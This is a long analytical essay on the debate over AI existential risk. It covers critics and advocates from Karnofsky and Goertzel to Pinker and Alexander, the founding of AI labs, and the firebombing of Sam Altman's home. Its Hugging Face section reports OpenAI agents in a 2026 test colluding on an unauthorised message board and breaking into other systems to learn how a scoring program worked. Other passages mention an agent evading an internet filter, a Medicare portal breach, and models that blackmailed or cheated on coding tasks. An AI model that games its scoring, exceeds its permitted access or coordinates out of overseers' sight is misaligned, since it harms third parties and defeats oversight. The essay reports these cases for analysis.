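Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute ignored a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but carries out the best-scoring action itself. He argued that a very intelligent tool would have no aims of its own and therefore no reason to deceive anyone, and that people could use it to study how to make an agent safe. Almost all software already worked as a tool, he said, yet the Institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent.

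Yudkowsky replied that calling a program a tool doesn't make it much easier to get the underlying mathematics right. Other readers pointed out that people who follow a complicated plan without understanding it could do as much harm as an agent. A systems administrator added that tools tend to turn into agents. Once a program reliably gave the right answers, the administrator would let it act with as little human input as possible.

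Later events gave both sides some support. The first version of ChatGPT mostly answered questions and left people to act on the answers, much as Karnofsky had expected. Companies then let similar models run programs and use the internet because customers wanted the work done for them, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead in a race. He thought anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, but the companies that now sell agents also pay for alignment research.

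Karnofsky's third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump from ordinary software to a machine far better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would first change the world so much that any earlier theory would be useless. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

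Multiplying Karnofsky's figures gives a less than 1 per cent chance that the Institute's theory would both matter and work. He didn't do this multiplication himself, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for his first figure. The early talk in support of the Institute had put the chance that current work would save humanity at 7 to 8 per cent.

### Competence and donations

A charity that hands out bed nets repeats something that has worked before, so donors can judge it by its results. The Institute was trying something new, so Karnofsky put more weight on the quality of the organisation. He complained that it had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his objections, and that its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, seemed to disagree with it about AI. He also thought that its staff and supporters believed themselves unusually rational but had few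 impressive achievements. He observed that someone can write enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player without being able to play. The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund reserved for that cause and wait for a better organisation. Withholding the money would also give the Institute a reason to improve.

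Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or mistaken but not yet answered by the Institute in clear writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. He later listed improvements, such as having three or four people regularly check the bank accounts. Karnofsky counted the concession in the Institute's favour.

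Muehlhauser's concessions show only that the Institute had wasted money and explained itself badly. Karnofsky could show that it had increased the danger only if his claims about Friendly agents and tools were right, and the Institute never came close to building a machine that could test them.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later Karnofsky was helping to run Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk partly because he changed his mind. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that he had stayed sceptical because so few people with relevant expertise were worried about the danger. He had guessed that experts had strong reasons not to worry and weren't bothering to explain them. The difference between tools and agents seemed likely to be one of them.

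He then got to know AI researchers, saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no academic field had real expertise in the question, because it combined technical and social problems that didn't belong to any branch of computer science.

Karnofsky had also become less suspicious of projects that can't learn from trial and error. Reading about the history of philanthropy, he found many people who seemed to have achieved a lot mainly by careful reasoning, even after he allowed for successes being easier to find than failures. He now thought a simple argument with no clear flaw deserved serious attention even if its conclusion was strange and uncomfortable. He wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind.

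His reversal carries some weight because he had publicly argued the other side and had to admit that he'd been too dismissive. But learning that experts have no good objection only removes a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous, without adding evidence that it is. His summary also didn't retract the claim that a superintelligence designed to be Friendly would probably be a disaster. MIRI itself has since moved towards that claim by calling for a halt.

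### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had served as the Institute's director of research, had complained in 2010 that its central argument was missing. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he described the idea as the claim that anyone who built an advanced AI without first proving it Friendly would very probably end the human race. He was trying to build one, so he had a personal interest in seeing the argument. He couldn't find it written out from premises to conclusion, so he reconstructed it himself:

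1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unlikely to care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so even an AI with roughly human values could go badly wrong.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level may improve itself too fast for anyone to stop it.
4. Unless its designers have proved it Friendly, the result will therefore probably be fatal.

Goertzel answered that nobody proposes to pick a mind at random. Engineers choose a design and can teach the system among people. He expected them to learn more about the ethics of AI by building and studying simple early systems than by looking for a proof beforehand.

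This answers the first premise well but not the second, which is about AI systems designed to share people's values. His complaint about the missing argument was fair regardless of who was right about AI. The Institute was telling engineers that their work might kill everyone but had not given them an argument they could check. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* later set one out at book length, and Elon Musk publicly recommended it shortly before he helped found an AI company.

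### From the warnings to the companies

In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, one of his fiercest critics, had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Worries about AI did contribute to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is unclear how much later the same technology would have arrived without those worries.

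Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and took its dangers seriously. He and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit and met Thiel through it, and he became one of their first investors. Google bought the company in 2014. Without the summit, Hassabis would probably have found the money elsewhere, perhaps later. A 2012 image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, developed without the Institute's help or influence, convinced much of the industry to invest in neural networks. The advocates may therefore have brought DeepMind forward by a year or two, and the field as a whole by less.

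They probably made a bigger difference to OpenAI, which Musk and Altman co-founded in 2015 (Reuters, *Musk and OpenAI jury trial to begin in spring next year*, 2025). In an email that year, later revealed in their court case, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop the development of AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and the company had built a chatbot before ChatGPT but hadn't released it to the general public. It hurried to catch up after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Without OpenAI, somebody would still have released such a product, but perhaps a year or more later.

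Yudkowsky considered the launch of OpenAI a disaster for humanity, so it is hard to blame him alone for it. But other advocates helped fund OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million, and Karnofsky joined its board.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried about safety. If they had stayed, they would probably have kept improving OpenAI's models, so their departure may have increased competition more than it sped up research overall. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race, but it joined the race after the release of ChatGPT started one.

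#### Are careful developers worth the lost time?

The usual defence, which follows from the race argument, is that somebody will build these systems, so it had better be careful people. Karnofsky came to hold a version of this view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he named a successful and careful AI laboratory as one of four things humanity needs, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and information security. A careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models and show its rivals that precautions are affordable.

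Whether a careful company does more good than harm depends partly on how much sooner it makes superintelligence arrive. Suppose safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by a tenth each year. A company that makes superintelligence arrive two years sooner has to cut the remaining risk by 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²) to make up for the lost research. If superintelligence arrives five years sooner, the company has to cut the risk by 41 per cent. The case for such companies is stronger if most useful safety research depends on them, since the risk would fall more slowly without them.

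The company also has to stay careful. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Musk later sued over its shift towards profit. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its original purpose. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, although it has voluntarily delayed a model. The defence is strongest for Anthropic, whose founders would probably have been building similar models anyway, and weakest for OpenAI, which gave Google a serious rival and a reason to hurry.

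### Marcus on governments and hype

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that people who said AGI was imminent had accelerated the technology they wanted to slow down. Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable, and he wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

In Marcus's account, the advocates' warnings gave AI companies free publicity, which was more convincing because the advocates seemed independent. The companies became rich by promising AGI, and the White House came to believe that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Amodei then resisted letting the government use Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, turned instead to Altman, who signed a contract that Marcus calls weak and full of loopholes.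 Marcus fears that armies will now use unreliable systems in war, and that people who have heard too many false alarms will ignore the warning when AGI really is close.

The writer Casey Mock accuses the advocates of treating politicians like game pieces and expecting them to respond sensibly to a careful argument. He thinks they never considered what impulsive officials would do after hearing that AI would decide the course of history. A government that hears about a powerful and dangerous technology may be more interested in acquiring it than in preventing the danger. In a well-known precedent, Albert Einstein signed a letter in 1939 warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the United States ended up building one.

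But Marcus doesn't name an investor or official who acted because of an advocate's warning. Investors could try ChatGPT themselves. Governments also wanted AI well before the warnings of 2023. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon began using it to analyse drone video. Without the advocates, several companies would still have been willing to sell Hegseth a useful product.

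How much the warnings explain governments' interest in the models therefore depends on how good the models are. If they are as poor as Marcus thinks, governments must want them so badly for some reason other than their abilities, and hype is a plausible one. But officials have an obvious reason to want models that can break into other companies' computers, whatever anyone says about extinction.

In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) chose to speak to more people. It reasoned that elected politicians want to please voters, so regulation becomes more likely as more of the public asks for it. This may be the best answer to Marcus, because voters who fear a technology can restrain officials who want it. But a message for the general public also reaches people who are desperate or mentally ill.

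### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. That morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away.

Prosecutors allege that he threw the bomb and then threatened to burn down the headquarters. They say he was carrying kerosene and a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", threatened Altman and listed other AI executives. *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Newsmax, quotes a statement the authorities attribute to him, that he must "lead by example" if he is going to advocate killing.

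He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis and denied that he had wanted to hurt anyone. In June, police were trying to find out whether a woman who had phoned his hotel was an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

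In July Ward said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gave 19 August as the date of his preliminary hearing, at which a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No court had yet ruled on his guilt or motive.

Some commentators called him an activist for PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators warned him about one they considered ambiguous. The group says he had no role in it and never attended its events. Fortune (2026) quoted a December 2025 post linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to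 actually act."

PauseAI condemned the attack and banned him. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible". Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that such violence is ineffective and would be immoral even if it worked.

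PauseAI also argued that groups like itself prevent violence, because frightened people with no peaceful way to act may act alone. This is plausible, but nobody can count the attacks a campaign has prevented. If the allegations are true, this case is a poor example, since the suspect had access to a peaceful group for two years.

### Does talk of extinction encourage violence?

Two days after the attack, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported the remark and the reply that AI executives had often predicted disaster too. Altman said that fear of AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Agustín Covarrubias, whose non-profit Kairos encourages people to work on AI risk,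 thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that some people could mistake an argument about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action, and said that preventing this required constant effort.

Abrams (2026) makes the fullest case for milder language in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. She argues that people who expect the world to end will tolerate more risk and may stop feeling bound by ordinary moral rules. Islamic State used a vision of the last days to mobilise its followers. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly twenty years of bombings by pointing to the disaster he thought technology would bring. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came from the rationalist community and feared AI. The suspect in the Altman case told podcast reporters before the attack that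 AI would probably end the human race.

All of these examples are people who became violent or are accused of violence, so they can't show how often apocalyptic beliefs lead to it. Abrams also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said that "we are living in the end times". That is about 100 million adults, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone, which suggests that such beliefs rarely lead to violence. Apocalyptic belief might still make violence slightly more likely, or help an already dangerous person choose a target.

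Nobody seems to have tested directly whether warnings about AI make people more willing to use violence. The closest evidence is about other kinds of speech. In a 2014 survey experiment, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors, such as talk of "fighting" for a policy, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. This finding is a reason to avoid the language of war, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a calm statement that AI may kill everyone. Robert Pape, who studies political violence at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or corporations when it supports their beliefs. If he is right, AI would probably attract some violence whatever the advocates said.

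Anger about AI also has sources other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. He said he found a note reading "No data centers", but the police had not announced a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres.

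#### A warning and a call to violence

The advocates' main reply is that a true warning is not incitement. Someone who warns that a factory is poisoning a town's water hasn't told anyone to burn the factory down, and the town would be worse off without the warning. American law makes a similar distinction. Under a 1969 Supreme Court decision, the government can punish speech as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

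Yudkowsky's critics think he went further in a 2023 *Time* article. He called for an international ban on training the largest AI systems and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Andreessen treated this as a call for violence. In a debate after the attack, Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI, replied that a treaty means little if nobody enforces it. His opponent, Steven Balik, said that anyone who mentions airstrikes deserves to be called a kind of terrorist.

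Shapira is right that a government enforcing a treaty is different from a man with a firebomb, just as an arrest is different from a kidnapping. But Yudkowsky was asking governments to threaten force, which could start a war, and people can reasonably oppose his plan for that reason.

The distinction also doesn't answer someone who asks why they should wait for governments if a few executives are about to kill everyone. Advocates need to be ready with one of the good answers to this. Attacking one executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and it would turn the public against the people asking for laws. Many people have also been certain that a catastrophe was coming and been wrong. If certainty justified killing, such people would kill innocent people to prevent disasters that were never going to happen.

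Abrams wants people to discuss AI on the basis of "facts and not fear", but some facts are frightening. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone can avoid saying that it certainly will. MIRI's staff, who believe that it will by default, can't say anything much milder without misleading people. They can still avoid calling individual engineers murderers, and can tell frightened people about lawful ways to act.

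Abrams directs much of her criticism at executives, who have more choices. She argues that if they believe their own warnings, they should develop AI carefully.

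## Whether the premise is sound, and whose predictions have held up

Warnings about superintelligence would be a waste of time if it were impossible, centuries away or harmless. The best sceptics argue that nobody has given good reasons to expect a sudden explosion of intelligence, or to think that a very capable machine would kill people. They don't claim to have proved that superintelligence is impossible, distant or harmless.

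### Thorstad on the intelligence explosion

David Thorstad, who disputed the mathematics of longtermism, also wrote "Against the singularity hypothesis", which Harris summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within months or years. He thinks this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect slower progress.

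Researchers make the easy discoveries first. Chip makers doubled the capacity of their hardware about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but they had to spend far more on research to do it, and by one estimate research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. A single slow component can also hold up everything else, and chips eventually run into physical and financial limits.

Better hardware may also add surprisingly little intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

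Thorstad then examines the arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than most people but far better at designing computers. Thorstad replies that the example shows at most that the rule held at one point, while an explosion needs it to hold at every stage. Bostrom argued that computers' capacity used to double every 18 months with roughly constant design effort, so cleverer designers would double it faster. Thorstad answers that the effort was never constant.

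The eighteen-fold fall in productivity is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds. Chips doubled in capacity about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If machines did all the research, and each doubling let them do 30 per cent more of it, the next doubling would take 12 per cent less time and progress would speed up. If each doubling let them do only 5 per cent more, the next would take about 9 per cent longer and progress would slow down. The outcome depends on how much more research a better machine can do, so Thorstad's evidence about chess and weather prediction counts more against an explosion than his evidence about chips.

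In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader cited a 2023 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In their economic models, growth accelerates even as ideas get harder to find, provided that AI can do most human work and people can turn the proceeds into more AI workers. A defender of Thorstad replied that diminishing returns were only one reason for doubt, and that most economists remain sceptical of such growth. Another reader asked what evidence would satisfy Thorstad, other than the explosion itself.

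Thorstad shows that the intelligence explosion is unproven, which is a good reason not to be confident in it. But even an unlikely explosion can still matter when the stakes are this high. He also argues only against a fast explosion. He could be right about the speed and superintelligence would still arrive if machines took thirty years to overtake people.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Erdil and Besiroglu take AI-driven growth seriously but do not expect AI to kill everyone. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so they have a commercial reason to think the danger is exaggerated.

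Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods give an AI preferences its makers didn't intend and can't predict. They compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with equally odd preferences would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution is the wrong comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains very little of what a brain later learns. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts all the network's connections directly, so it is more like learning. If a child grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, you can predict that the child will condemn it too. This is a strong objection, but upbringing is not a very reassuring comparison either. Parents have the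 advantage that a child's brain evolved to learn from other people, and some children still reject what they were taught.

Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book lacks evidence. Its main chapter on the subject relies on a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an imaginary company. But its online appendix lists real cases, such as a model that used blackmail, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human faults, not alien ones, and that they are rare in chatbots.

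A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a superintelligence would not need alien preferences to be dangerous, because a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster. Whether a superintelligence's faults are human still matters, because people have long experience spotting and restraining cheats.

The charge in the essay's title concerns how Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI systems' good behaviour. Millions of people use these systems every day and rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained the systems to sound friendly, so their friendliness reveals little about their motives. Barnett and colleagues say the same reasoning could be used to argue that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office may be plotting to poison everyone.

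People trust the colleague because they know from experience that poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines, and the two sides disagree about how common bad motives would be among them. If a well-meaning AI would behave well in 99 per cent of tests, and one hiding its motives would do so in 95 per cent, good behaviour in one test should barely change anyone's opinion. But Yudkowsky and Soares still need evidence that hidden motives are likely. They say that most goals that could make an AI act nicely would lead to disaster if it pursued them hard enough. But as Goertzel objected in 2010, engineers don't pick a mind at random.

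The two sides also disagree about whether engineers can learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve the problem while AI is still too weak to kill everyone, and that the solution must then work the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world. OpenAI's models became much easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, noticed problems and fixed them.

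Gradual progress would help a great deal with faults that weak systems also have, but less with a system that misbehaved only once it could get away with it, because that system would pass all the earlier tests. This possibility is reasonable to worry about and very hard to refute.

### Four objections from 2007

In 2007 Sotala answered fourteen common objections to the Singularity and Friendly AI, and later events have tested four of those objections.

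One objection was that it was too early to think about safety. Sotala replied that engineers need decades to develop a habit of caution unless a catastrophe teaches them, and mentioned the designers and operators of Chernobyl. He also quoted Yudkowsky's worry that the industry would perfect powerful methods that nobody could make safe. Neural networks were one such method, because their users cannot tell how they reach a decision. Nearly all leading AI systems in 2026 are neural networks, and their makers still understand only part of what happens inside them.

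It was therefore not too early to worry in 2007, but useful technical work may not have been possible yet, as Karnofsky later suspected. AI companies now train language models that are very different from the machines the Singularity Institute was planning for.

Another objection was that progress would be gradual and that safety methods would appear along the way. Sotala described how progress might instead accelerate. If the first AI takes two years to design its successor, the second takes one year, the third six months and so on, then an endless series of generations would take only four years. Nothing like this has happened. OpenAI took seven years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-6, and people did most of the work.

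The objection has so far been right about the pace but only half right about the methods. Developers did find methods, such as training models on people's ratings of their answers, which made chatbots far more helpful and obedient. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to pause some of their work because their precautions had failed.

The critics did worse with the idea that people could build AI systems as pure advisers, like Karnofsky's tools. Sotala expected competition to defeat it, because a company that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that doesn't. Chatbots were advisers for a short time, but Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that by 2026 a large and growing share of programmers supervised agents that wrote the code, and that these agents could create other agents to help.

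The last of the four was that machines would never hold positions of power. Sotala thought people would hand more decisions to machines as the machines became more reliable. One of his readers pointed to the Copenhagen metro, which runs without drivers. In 2025 Albania's prime minister appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, although people remained legally responsible for it. No machine yet governs anything important by itself, but few people would now rule that out.

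#### Brain scans, nanotechnology and evolution

Sotala's expectations about how AI would arrive have held up less well. He thought faster computers and better brain scans would probably produce it "in the near future". One team had already simulated a second of activity in something as complex as half a mouse brain, and researchers on IBM's Blue Brain project hoped to simulate a whole human brain. He also expected molecular nanotechnology, which would build machines atom by atom, to supply enormous computing power and a thorough map of the brain.

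The Blue Brain Project ended in 2024 without simulating a human brain, and the predicted nanotechnology does not exist. That year, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

If neither of these worked, Sotala expected programmers to evolve an AI by simulating natural selection. Engineers instead produced modern language models by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, though they use evolutionary methods for some problems. In 2022 Sotala added a notice that the page was outdated.

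He was right about a more general point, that people with enough computing power might produce a mind by trial and error without understanding how it works. This fairly describes how companies build AI today, and it is one reason they find it hard to control. The advocates therefore predicted the danger of opaque machines better than they predicted how the machines would be built, and a specific safety plan funded in 2007 would probably have been designed for the wrong technology.

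### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. It meant to keep the agents apart, but METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Singal writes that they also broke into OpenAI's infrastructure, and that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

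METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Advocates had predicted several features of this attack. They had long said that a machine can do harm without malice, and often gave the example of a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The agents attacked another company because this seemed useful for their task. Vinge had doubted in 1993 that people could keep a clever machine confined. Sotala had warned that AI systems could copy themselves and share what they learned, and this attack was so alarming partly because of the number of agents involved.

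But the incident is weak evidence for the claim that AI will kill everyone. The agents sought information about a scoring program, not power over people, and about 500 of them did not join the attack. Their motive was also fairly easy to understand, since a system being tested has an obvious reason to seek a high score. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named "reward hacking", or finding an unintended way to score well, as one of the most plausible future risks. Barnett's group predicted the fault better than anyone who expected incomprehensible alien desires, but the advocates better predicted how far a system might go because of it.

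OpenAI stopped the agents and studied what they had done, as people who trust in gradual improvement would expect. But in September another of its agents got around a filter on its internet access, so what OpenAI learned in July had not been enough to prevent another failure.

Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a sceptical conclusion from a different breach, in which an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. He thinks the real danger is mundane and that AI companies' obsession with "a coming machine god" makes it worse. Ordinary security would have helped in both cases, but most security teams defend against people who intend to break in, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

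### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Alexander complained that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous" and said it was time for Pinker to defend the charge in front of someone who would argue back.

Pinker (2026) refused six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling competitive debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He wrote that they reward clever put-downs and reduce a complicated question to two sides. He had taken part in only one, which Malcolm Gladwell began by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, but still considered most of the doom scenarios preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser.

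Pinker argued that these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. He also thought the scenarios were based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing a report in The Decoder, says Pinker admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He said he took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, but thought careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control would protect people from them better than talk of doom would.

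#### Alexander's answer

In his reply, Alexander wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He saw no good reason for progress to stop just short of human level.

He answered Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity by saying that abilities tend to go together. This is true of people, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. It also seems true of AI, since one study found that a single factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between models' scores. He also cited a spoof paper from 2017, which argued that no machine could ever be larger than a human because things can be tall, heavy or wide in different ways, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

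The joke works against anyone who says that "more intelligent" has no meaning. It works less well against Pinker's claim about experiments. A cleverer biologist may choose better experiments but still has to wait for the cells to grow. Such waits could slow an AI down considerably, but they would not make it safe, because people also have to learn by observation and the AI would only have to learn faster than they do.

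The single factor is also weaker evidence than it seems. Newer models usually have more computing power and training data, so they improve at many things at once, but this doesn't establish that they will keep improving beyond human level.

Alexander's best evidence was a timeline of Pinker's doubts about AI. In 2019 Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 he and Alexander took part in a discussion of GPT-3, which could not reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. According to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI systems could not work out that someone alive in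 the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially.

Pinker was wrong about what language models would be able to do, and he seems to have admitted it, but he could still be right about what goals they will have. The advocates' predictions have held up better on capabilities than on goals. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee that language models would become so capable while remaining so easy to make friendly.

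#### The complaint about conduct

Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". In September he had accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people fear AI because they are male, that their unconventional lives make them untrustworthy, and that they deserve to be laughed out of the room. Pinker replied that he had never called Alexander names or publicly disagreed with him, and that criticising an idea is different from attacking a person.

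That distinction is sound, but Pinker has not always kept to it. In comments reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements. He said these movements had "jumped the shark" by moving from malaria prevention to filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. These comments criticize a group of people and how they think, and Alexander belongs to that group.

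Alexander's proposal wasn't an especially fair way to examine the question either. He agreed with Pinker that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and admitted he had wanted to read Pinker's words aloud to him, ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence, and watch him squirm.

In 2023 Pinker also made the serious argument that the case for doom depends on one dubious assumption after another. If an argument needs six independent assumptions and each is 70 per cent likely, the chance that all six are true is only about 12 per cent. This is a good reason to reject near certainty of doom, but a 12 per cent chance is still far too high to ignore.

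Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, using Alexander's "Really? Really?" as a heading. Pinker ridicules "AI 2027", an April 2025 scenario that Alexander helped write. In one of the scenario's endings, an AI cures most diseases, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that the forecasters had called 2027 the most likely year, which was only about six weeks away.

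The new year will not settle much, because the forecasters' median dates were somewhat later than 2027 and the killing in the passage Pinker quotes takes place in mid-2030. The next year or two can test the scenario's claims about machines' abilities, but not its claims about extinction. Alexander has put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at between one in five and one in three, and he doesn't claim that it would happen in this way.

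### What the forecasters expect

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk about Bostrom's book, says the physicists could calculate the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so people have to rely on experts' guesses, which differ enormously.

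*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Seventy-two per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Most were academics with no company affiliation, so advertising for an employer doesn't explain their answers.

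The survey is limited because its question covers disasters that people would survive, and because researchers who thought the subject silly may not have replied. Field's survey also suggests that many experts barely know the arguments. Some who know them well are no less worried. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called an estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade "not unreasonable", according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

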